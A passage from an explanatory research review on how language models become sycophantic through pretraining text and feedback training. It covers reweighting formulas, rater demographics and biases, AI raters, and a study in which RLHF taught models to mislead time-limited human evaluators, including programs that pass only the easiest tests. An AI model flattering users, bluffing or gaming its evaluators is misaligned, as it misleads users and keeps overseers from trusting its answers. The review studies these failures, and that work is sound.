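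A better measurement would use a direction taken from ordinary prose. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and found that the similarity between them was below 0.5, even though each could steer the model. Yang and colleagues compared their direction with a second one and found a similarity of 0.89 to 0.96, but they had built both from the same kind of multiple-choice question. Scoring web pages along the direction from the Alex passages would show whether the low scores for pretraining text depend on the multiple-choice format.

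### Replies that won votes

The Reddit pairs are the most direct evidence on whether votes favor sycophancy. Each pair has a post and two human replies, one of which users clearly preferred. Both replies scored below the models' own pretraining text, but Yang and colleagues warn that human writing differs in style from most of the training data, which could lower both scores. The difference between the two replies' scores is therefore more reliable.

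The reply Reddit voters preferred scored higher in only 52 or 53 percent of pairs, and its average lead was 0.006 to 0.010. In the data for preference training, the preferred answers led by 0.020 to 0.025, two to four times as much. Reddit voters therefore seem to favor this quality slightly, but less than the people and models whose choices developers use to train assistants. Votes might still reward jokes or a confident tone, which the direction wasn't designed to detect.

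Forum readers can also reward bluntness. Only 6.7 percent of the human replies in the ELEPHANT benchmark to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong validated the writer emotionally. The base models did so in 14 to 20 percent of their coherent replies, far less often than after SFT. People condemning someone are bound to be blunt, so this forum isn't typical. But it shows that not all text written for votes teaches flattery, and a model might learn to please or to scold depending on which community its prompt resembles.

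### Changing the amount of engagement-driven text

Neither research group varied a model's training text, so neither can say what engagement-driven text causes. An experiment could train several copies of the same base model with different proportions of such text, for example none, 10 percent and 30 percent. The rest of the training would have to be identical, and the text replacing the engagement-driven text should match it in topic and length. Otherwise a copy trained on more advertising might differ because it was trained on fewer textbooks. All the text should date from before late 2022, to exclude chatbots' answers.

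For a tighter comparison, one copy of the model could train on highly rated forum comments and another on poorly rated comments from the same discussions. The two sets would have similar vocabulary and style and differ mainly in whether readers approved.

The researchers would then measure how often each copy flattered people unprompted, before and after the same SFT, and how much feedback training it needed to reach a given rate of flattery. If the engagement hypothesis is right, copies trained on more approval-winning text should start with a higher rate of flattery and need less feedback training. If those copies only became better at predicting which comments would win votes, the text would have taught them about approval without making them seek it. OLMo 3's direction for sycophancy appeared after about 13 billion tokens, so fairly small training runs might show when the concept forms.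 The habit of flattering people could take much longer to appear, so the absence of flattery in a small run would be inconclusive.

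## How feedback training reweights what a model already says

A model that already flatters people fairly often should need less feedback training to become a habitual flatterer than one that rarely does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that can be used to calculate how much less. They analyze an idealized kind of training that can only make a model's existing answers more or less likely. Researchers disagree about whether real training has the same limit.

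### The formula

Feedback training usually pursues reward while limiting how far the model may move from its starting point. A number called beta (β) sets the balance, and a larger β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. If training struck this balance perfectly, the new probability of every answer would be

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here e is about 2.718, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the answers the model gave before training.

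Suppose someone shows a model a clumsy poem, and the model either praises it or points out its faults. Praise earns a reward of 1 and honest criticism earns 0. At β = 2, the formula multiplies the probability of praise by e², or about 7.4, and the probability of criticism by 1. If the model praised such poems 2 percent of the time before training, the two products are 0.148 and 0.98. Dividing the first by their sum gives a new rate of 13 percent. At β = 4, the new rate is 53 percent.

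Real flattery comes in many versions that earn different rewards. Let p be the old rate of flattery, m₁ the average of e^(β × reward) over the flattering answers, and m₀ the same average over the others. Then Z is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and the new rate is p × m₁ ÷ Z. Subtracting the old rate and simplifying gives

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Flattery becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀ and less common if it is smaller. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model flatters half the time and about 0.02 when it flatters 2 percent of the time. It is close to zero when the model almost never or almost always flatters.

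This gives a model some protection when it knows the answer. If it is confident in its answer whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training can hardly raise its rate of agreement. Yao and colleagues found that later training makes models much more confident on multiple-choice questions, which should help. This doesn't help with requests for advice, where models often already validate the user before preference training begins.

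### What a low base rate costs

In the poem example, training multiplies the odds of praise by e^β. The table shows the result for three base rates.

| Base rate of praise | Rate at β = 2 | Rate at β = 4 | β needed to reach half | Average number of samples until the first praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 13 percent | 53 percent | 3.9 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 percent | 5 percent | 6.9 | 1,000 |
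| 1 in a million | 0.0007 percent | 0.005 percent | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The rarest behavior needs a β only about three and a half times as large as the most common one does. But the formula uses the reward of every possible answer, including answers the model never writes, while real training learns from samples. If InstructGPT had answered each of the 31,000 or so prompts in its last training stage once, a behavior with a 2 percent base rate would have appeared about 620 times, and training could have reinforced it from the start. A behavior with a rate of one in a million would have had a 97 percent chance of never appearing.

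Knowledge from pretraining makes exploitation easier because, if a trick is already common in the model's outputs, feedback training needs only a modest β and few samples to make it a habit. Otherwise the trick may never appear in the samples. The million-sample wait is a worst case, though, because it assumes that the behavior has no milder form. A model that earns reward for polite encouragement may start to produce stronger praise, which training can then reinforce.

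### Behaviors that come in degrees

The general theorem covers any quality one can measure in an answer, such as its length or how much it praises the user. If g is that measure, then

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) ÷ Z

Cov is the covariance over the model's old answers. It is positive if answers with a high g tend to have a high reward. Training therefore increases any trait that tends to come with higher reward among the answers the model already gives, even if no rater cared about that trait.

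When β is small, the change is roughly β times the covariance of g with the reward itself. For a yes-or-no behavior, this equals β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap, which is the mean reward of answers that show the behavior minus the mean reward of those that don't. Light training therefore makes the behavior more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative.

The difference in average reward may not decide the direction of heavy training. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses, and simple numbers reproduce it. Suppose flattering replies always earn a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 honest replies earn 0 and the other, an exceptionally helpful one, earns 3. Honest replies then earn 0.03 on average, so light training favors flattery, which rises from 2 percent of replies to about 4.5 percent at β = 1. At β = 3 it falls to 0.5 percent, because the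 formula multiplies the probability of an exceptionally helpful honest reply by about 8,100 and that of a flattering reply by only about 20. Similarly, if a few flattering replies earned very high rewards, heavy training could favor flattery even where light training favors honesty.

Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

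change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, only answers near the top of the reward model's ranking keep much weight. This formula describes best-of-N sampling exactly, whereas real training only approximates the other formula. In the poem example, best-of-N returns praise whenever at least one of the N answers contains it. If 2 percent of the model's answers contain praise, this is more likely than not with 35 samples.

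### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Reward models are commonly built on the assumption that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Under this assumption, a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the praise in 73 percent of comparisons. If they chose it in 55 percent, the gap would be 0.2, and raising praise from 2 percent to 50 percent would require a β of about 19 instead of 3.9.

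Under this assumption, Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is positive exactly when the log odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one are positive on average across all comparisons. Winning most comparisons isn't enough. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers beat a correcting one 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are so absurd that they win only 0.5 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of all comparisons, but their average reward is lower, so light training would make agreement less common. Raters who slightly prefer agreement in most cases, perhaps because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake, can still teach a model to agree less if they strongly dislike the worst cases.

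To measure how often the gap is positive, the team used factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer or objects to the model's first answer. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with a hidden instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

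The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and did so slightly more often when the user objected than when the user suggested an answer. The share was similar for all three models, so using a larger one didn't help.

The team then applied best-of-N to a different model, which had been through SFT. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less so on prompts with a negative gap. The same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers, so this is weaker confirmation than it might seem, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's answers predicts what happens to another's. A version of the second model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but comparing two released models can't establish that the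 measured gaps were the cause.

Another problem is that the hidden instructions may have made answers supporting the user sound more encouraging or assertive, and the reward models may have been scoring that tone. This matters less for the claim about raters, since a preference for an assertive tone regardless of accuracy is also an error a model can exploit.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

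Real training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, and an update that improves one answer also changes others. Training might therefore produce answers that the base model would almost never give. If it often did, then even a base model that rarely exploited raters could easily learn to do so. Most of the evidence on this comes from tasks where a program checks the answers instead of a rater, but training on those tasks also samples answers and reinforces the rewarded ones.

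Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. A base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard school mathematics problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

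They also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning stayed within the limits of their base models. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did go beyond its base model. A model can therefore learn new habits from examples, and it may learn flattery this way when developers fine-tune it on another assistant's replies.

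The researchers call the main effect of training more efficient sampling, and others call it sharpening. The effect doesn't match the formula exactly. In one run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while success within 256 attempts fell. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem, so success should rise for any number of attempts. Training evidently loses some answers it should favor, probably because it seldom samples correct solutions to hard problems, so nothing preserves them while updates from easier problems change the model.

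The word "sharpening" also has a narrower meaning, which *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) contrasts with training on a task reward. In this sense, sharpening makes a model more confident in whatever it already prefers, for example by squaring each answer's probability and rescaling. If we treat praise and criticism of the poem as one answer each, squaring cuts the rate of praise from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. Feedback training can make an uncommon behavior common only because the reward comes from outside the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies the case without such a reward, in which a model trains on its own judgments of its answers. Such a model can't gain information it lacked, but it can learn to give right away the good answers it would otherwise find only by repeated sampling.

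In the experiment closest to the question about training text, *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) pretrained small models on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the rest. If a model has learned flattery from text as one of several ways of answering, feedback training could amplify it in the same way.

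More recent work extends the pattern to agents, which use tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three benchmarks. Given a simple program to help them use the tools, the base models often solved more tasks at least once in 128 attempts than the finished versions did. The largest Gemma 4 model tested solved 87.6 percent of simulated shopping tasks at least once before further training and 56 percent after it, while the share it solved every time rose from none to 26 percent. The researchers ran the finished models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably lowered their scores.

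Other studies did find new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with problems whose usual solution was too long for the model's output limit. After reinforcement learning, the model solved them reliably within 16 attempts, while the pretrained model had practically no chance even with 1,024. *KARL* (2026) reports that its search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. But 16 attempts may be too few to show that the ability was new, since the base models in Yue's tests often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

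According to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), an image generator trained by reinforcement learning produced a correct picture for 20 of 398 prompts on which its base model had failed in all 128 attempts. Given 1,024 attempts, the base model succeeded on 10 of those 20. So about half of the abilities that seemed new were ones the base model already had but rarely showed. It may have had the rest too, but showed them too rarely for them to be useful in practice.

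The length and order of training also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training and found that the base model could solve them all within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from better formatting, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which the researchers consider a modest but real gain in reasoning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the success rate on a single attempt but slightly lowered it within 32 attempts. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to models saved during pretraining, both measures rose.

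### When a rare success is enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results conflict mainly because the models started from different states. Reinforcement learning amplifies a solution the model sometimes produces. If the model has all the necessary skills but doesn't combine them, it may or may not learn to do so. If it lacks one of the skills, reinforcement learning alone will probably fail.

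Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Three small models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required combining them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third, from the Gemma family, solved 48 percent on a single attempt.

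According to its training logs, Gemma learned while the other two models were stuck because it could already solve a few of the training problems before reinforcement learning. It had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, so its success rate may have been as low as one in 21,000 attempts, and that was enough to get started. Supervised examples of the combined task helped the other models. After 100 examples, one of them succeeded 6 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45 percent. These are tiny models on an artificial task, but the results are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning needs complete successes to reward, though it may not need many.

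Ordinary flattery meets that condition, because models already flatter users often after SFT. By then, they also commonly give in when a user objects without giving a reason, which most base models rarely do. So whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model matters little for these behaviors. It matters more for elaborate ways of exploiting raters, such as a long argument with one false step that a hurried reader will miss. A model could write good arguments and plausible false statements and still never combine them in this way. If it did so even occasionally and earned a high rating, Qu's experiment suggests that the habit could quickly become common.

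### The same advantage for honest answers

The formula applies equally to flattery and honesty. A model that has learned from ordinary text how to flatter has also learned how to explain, correct and admit uncertainty, and training can amplify those answers just as easily. If a model flatters 75 percent of the time after SFT, feedback training at β = 2 raises that rate to 96 percent when flattery's reward is 1 higher than honesty's, and lowers it to 29 percent when honesty's is 1 higher. In the best-of-N experiment, selection likewise reduced sycophancy wherever the reward model scored corrections higher.

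Developers can also change the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the poem example the penalty is 1, which cancels the gap and leaves praise at 2 percent. The penalty only holds the rate where it was, so a model that already flatters 75 percent of the time would keep doing so. The method also needs a program that reliably detects agreement with a user's mistake, because a model trained against an unreliable detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The team hasn't tested the method in training.

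The symmetry breaks down when correct answers are much rarer than wrong ones that please raters, which is likely on questions that are hard for the model. Suppose a model answers such a question correctly 1 percent of the time, gives a convincing wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and otherwise answers "I don't know." Raters score the correct answer 1, the convincing wrong answer 0.8, and "I don't know" 0. At β = 4, the model gives the convincing wrong answer 86 percent of the time and the correct answer only 6 percent of the time, even though raters score the correct answer highest. The correct answer would not become the more common of the two until β reached about 17.

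## The people who rate, compared with the public

The direction of feedback training depends on the reward gap, which depends on who the raters are. A model learns from ordinary text how people in general react to praise or a confident tone. But the people who grade chatbots are mostly workers selected, instructed and paid by companies, or enthusiasts who vote on a website. A model's knowledge of the public helps it exploit these raters only where they make the same mistakes as the public.

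### Who the raters have been

OpenAI found InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI's screening test measured how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Of the 19 contractors who later answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

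These contractors mostly ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. A contractor who preferred a smooth answer with a doubtful fact may therefore have been following instructions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the raters behind hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference data. Most worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Early on, about 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data. Anthropic chose which raters to keep by how well they wrote, expecting good writers to judge well too. The raters wrote their own messages to the model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more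 helpful and honest one, using their own idea of "helpful".

Anthropic told these workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. They often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect their data, 68 percent of the workers were White, about 80 percent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 percent had a degree. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 are less specific and mainly describe the tasks and the outside platforms that manage the workers.

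Public datasets made for research draw on larger groups. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two of them. For MultiPref, 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific rated about 225 examples each. The organizers counted people with a relevant level of education as experts, so an expert may still know nothing about the topic of a particular example. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 Americans rated roughly 75 examples each.

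Academic studies give some idea of pay and time:

- In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers paid Prolific's recommended rate of $12 an hour for text labeling.
- In *Context Does Matter* (2024), experienced Mechanical Turk workers earned 40 cents for each piece of dialogue they rated, or about $14 an hour, which works out to 1 minute 43 seconds per item.
- In *DOC* (2022), raters comparing long stories earned $1.20 per comparison, at a target of $20 an hour, which allows 3.6 minutes.

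Developers may pay more, especially for specialists, but a rater with two minutes per item can't check much.

Public comparison sites, by contrast, don't screen their voters or tell them what to value. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor asks a question, sees two answers, usually from different models, and votes for the better one.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined which features of a reply Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred when the others were equal. The regression correctly predicted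 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply won a comparison. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. If a sycophantic reply wins 56 percent of comparisons, the reward gap is only 0.24, so light training would make sycophancy only slightly more common.

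The team also tested how raters respond to the most convincing flattery. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, had a model write 4,096 replies agreeing with the user. A reward model then picked the best one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, partly because it reasonably marked down corrections that gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

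Crowdworkers also usually preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's message, and Sharma and colleagues did not let them look anything up. Some may have been unable to tell which argument was right, and others may have shared the misconception.

Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and two forms of sycophancy increased during that training. Feedback sycophancy means judging a text more favorably when the user likes it. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as analyzing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's because the user said she wrote it. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced mimicry when Sharma and colleagues applied it to an earlier Claude model. It also reduced answer sycophancy, in which a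 user's suggestion changes the answer to a factual question. The effect of a reward model evidently depends on the model and the method it is used with.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for social sycophancy, compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 personal requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to avoid recommending an action or to accept the user's framing.

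Raters can also be right to prefer agreement, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). This grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 percent of 299 test examples. Besides hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, they used Community Alignment, which records the choices of people in five countries and is meant to capture differences in values. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

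| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

When the two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Some of these wins were deserved. For valid factual claims, the difference was more than 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena.

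The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the preference for agreement was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in hh-rlhf and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters also favored agreement more when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while in hh-rlhf the preference fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. Part of the Chatbot Arena result may arise because the more agreeable model also writes better or longer replies, and the analysis doesn't separate these qualities from agreement.

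A confident tone can also mislead a reward model. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of replies written by people, and in each of its three most confident mistakes it preferred a polished reply with misleading information to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, one reply to a question about US presidential elections was "I don't know", and the other explained the Electoral College fluently but got the numbers wrong. The preference is easy to understand because the honest reply was useless, but training on it would teach a model to bluff.

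### How well models predict raters

A reward model predicts raters' choices. OpenAI divided InstructGPT's contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of choices by contractors they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4 percent for those they had been trained on. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

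Chatbots do about as well without such training. In *TaP* (2025), three Chinese doctoral students chose between pairs of replies and agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time. Several language models agreed with the students at about the same rate, reaching 90.33 percent in the best case. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used chatbots to produce preference labels for training, giving each one the human raters' guidelines and up to eight labeled examples.

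These results support the claim's second step more directly than the forecasting experiments do, because they concern the same judgment a rater makes. But like GPT-4 in those experiments, these chatbots had been trained further after pretraining, so their accuracy doesn't show what a base model has learned about raters.

People are also inconsistent, which limits how well anything can predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and favored the same reply both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If each person has a stable preference but follows it only some of the time, they must follow it 80 percent of the time to produce that result, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect predictor of their stable preferences would then match only 80 percent of their choices.

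Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two feedback datasets leaned in particular directions. A model could exploit that pattern, whereas random inconsistency would favor no particular kind of answer. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of what a reward model learns may therefore be the habits of people who have no settled opinion.

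Models are worse at predicting how particular people or groups differ. They exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and their forecasts for a country can look realistic but misjudge effects there. This weakness matters less in feedback training, because a standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who reads it. The trained model gains by pleasing the average rater, and would need to tell raters apart only if the reward depended on each person's reaction.

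### Rating answers to one's own prompts

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies than when a stranger rates them. Raters who share a user's mistake are more likely to favor replies that agree with it. The person who wrote the prompt always shares the mistake, but a stranger may not.

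Suppose one person in ten wrongly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. In 70 percent of comparisons, believers prefer a reply that agrees with them, while everyone else prefers that reply in 30 percent. If the believers rate replies to their own questions, the agreeing reply wins 70 percent of comparisons. If randomly chosen strangers rate the same replies, it wins 34 percent. The difference would be much smaller for a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

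The conjecture remains untested, but the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared offer a hint. Anthropic's workers and Chatbot Arena's voters rated replies to their own messages, and both favored agreement more than the Community Alignment raters did. The datasets also differ in their raters, questions, models and instructions, though. Anthropic's workers were writing messages for pay, so they may not have cared much about the answers. A Chatbot Arena voter with a real dispute might care a lot, which could explain why those voters favored agreement with invalid moral claims so much more.

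Experiments with users show that people like agreement in their own conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot about topics they had chosen. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to report that it gave the most useful advice.

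*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a 2026 study, also reports that participants gave a chatbot designed to be objective a lower average score for respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 versus 4.47) and were less satisfied with it. But they rated the ordinary version of the chatbot about as highly as the sycophantic ones. People may mark a chatbot down for bluntness but not reward extra flattery.

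Neither experiment had strangers rate the same conversations. Strangers might reward comfort less reliably, because they often can't tell what the writer feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outside annotators' labels for the emotions in posts agreed poorly with the writers' own. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test the conjecture cleanly, researchers could show the same replies to the person who wrote the prompt and to several strangers, then train a reward model on each set of choices.

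### A tactic that pleases the public but not the raters

Suppose a chatbot can end its medical advice with "You have nothing to worry about", whether or not that is true. The public prefers replies with this reassurance 55 to 45. Trained raters, whose guidelines warn against it, prefer replies without it 60 to 40. Under the usual assumption that a difference in reward equals the log odds of being preferred, the reassurance changes the reward by ln(55/45) = +0.20 if the public rates the replies and by ln(40/60) = -0.41 if the trained raters do.

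Suppose also that the model reassures people in 20 percent of its replies before training. The reweighting formula then gives these rates:

| Who rates | Reward gap | Rate at β = 2 | Rate at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | +0.20 | 27 percent | 36 percent |
| Trained raters | -0.41 | 10 percent | 5 percent |

A model that had learned from ordinary text that reassurance works would be right about the public in both cases, but feedback training with trained raters would still make the reassurance rarer. If a developer combined equal numbers of comparisons from the two groups, the reassurance would win 47.5 percent of them, a gap of -0.10, and become slightly less common. Adding users' thumbs-up ratings would bring the result closer to the public's preference.

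Raters may also have weaknesses that the public lacks. A worker who only has to choose between two replies may never click a broken link that a user who needs the page would discover. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes another weakness, that raters' emotional state and what they have recently seen affect their choices, but its predictions are untested. Ordinary text would teach a model little about errors specific to rating, so the model would have to learn to exploit them during feedback training.

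### When a model does the rating

Developers now often use language models as raters. A model doesn't get bored, and it may be able to check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* eventually used several models with web search, which could look up when the Suez Canal opened. Knowledge of human weaknesses helps the trained model exploit an AI rater only if the rater shares those weaknesses.

AI raters may well share weaknesses. In *TaP*, the models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, well above the students' rate. Human raters' individual mistakes partly cancel out, but if several models make the same mistake, adding more such models won't remove it from the reward. A model trained on similar text might also predict an AI rater's judgments more easily than a person's.

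Even good instructions can lead an AI rater to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria and trained a small Llama model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a version trained with criteria that played those values down. The effect was small and came from one model, and the team had picked 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

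Written criteria also make the problem easier to correct. The reward in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) combines scores on separate criteria, so its designers can see how much sycophancy contributes and penalize it more. When they raised the penalty, the reward model's ratings of the same content depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

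## Training a model on the approval of hurried evaluators

Raters' preferences give a model an opportunity to exploit them, but training may not lead the model to do so. To find out, researchers have to train a model on flawed approval and then check whether people accept more of its wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with human judges on two tasks that have an answer key, to test whether a model would learn to mislead people without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so.

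### Two tasks and three training rewards

The first task was reading comprehension on the public dataset QuALITY. Each question comes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), and three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct answer. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it.

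The second task was to write a Python program that solves an exercise from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Each exercise has about 34 unit tests, which run the program on a given input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The models had 7 billion parameters each. For reading, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 exercises with correct programs. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards that imitated human judgment:

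- The task-specific reward for reading came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers with arguments. People had written some of the arguments and GPT-4 the others.
- The general reward for reading came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- The programming reward was a simple rule. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its exercise.

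The programming rule imitated people fairly well. Its correlation with evaluators' later judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation among the evaluators' own judgments (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with their judgments at only 0.49.

People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had written which answer. For reading, the judges were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, which is too short for most people to read all of it. For programming, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

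These judges had advantages that many raters lack. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and kept those who did well enough in a training round. They dropped readers who agreed blindly with the model, for example. They also paid more for correct judgments, with readers earning $3 for a correct one and $1.50 for a wrong one.

### More approval without more correct answers

The team compared how often the model was correct, how often evaluators approved its answer, and how often they accepted a wrong answer. They measured the last of these, the false positive rate, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The table also gives the evaluators' overall error rate, which includes correct answers they rejected. All figures are percentages, except the changes in approval, which are in percentage points.

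| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before training | 42.9 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, after training | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| False positive rate, before training | 41.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| False positive rate, after training | 65.1 | 70.2 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. (An evaluator who chose "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer.)

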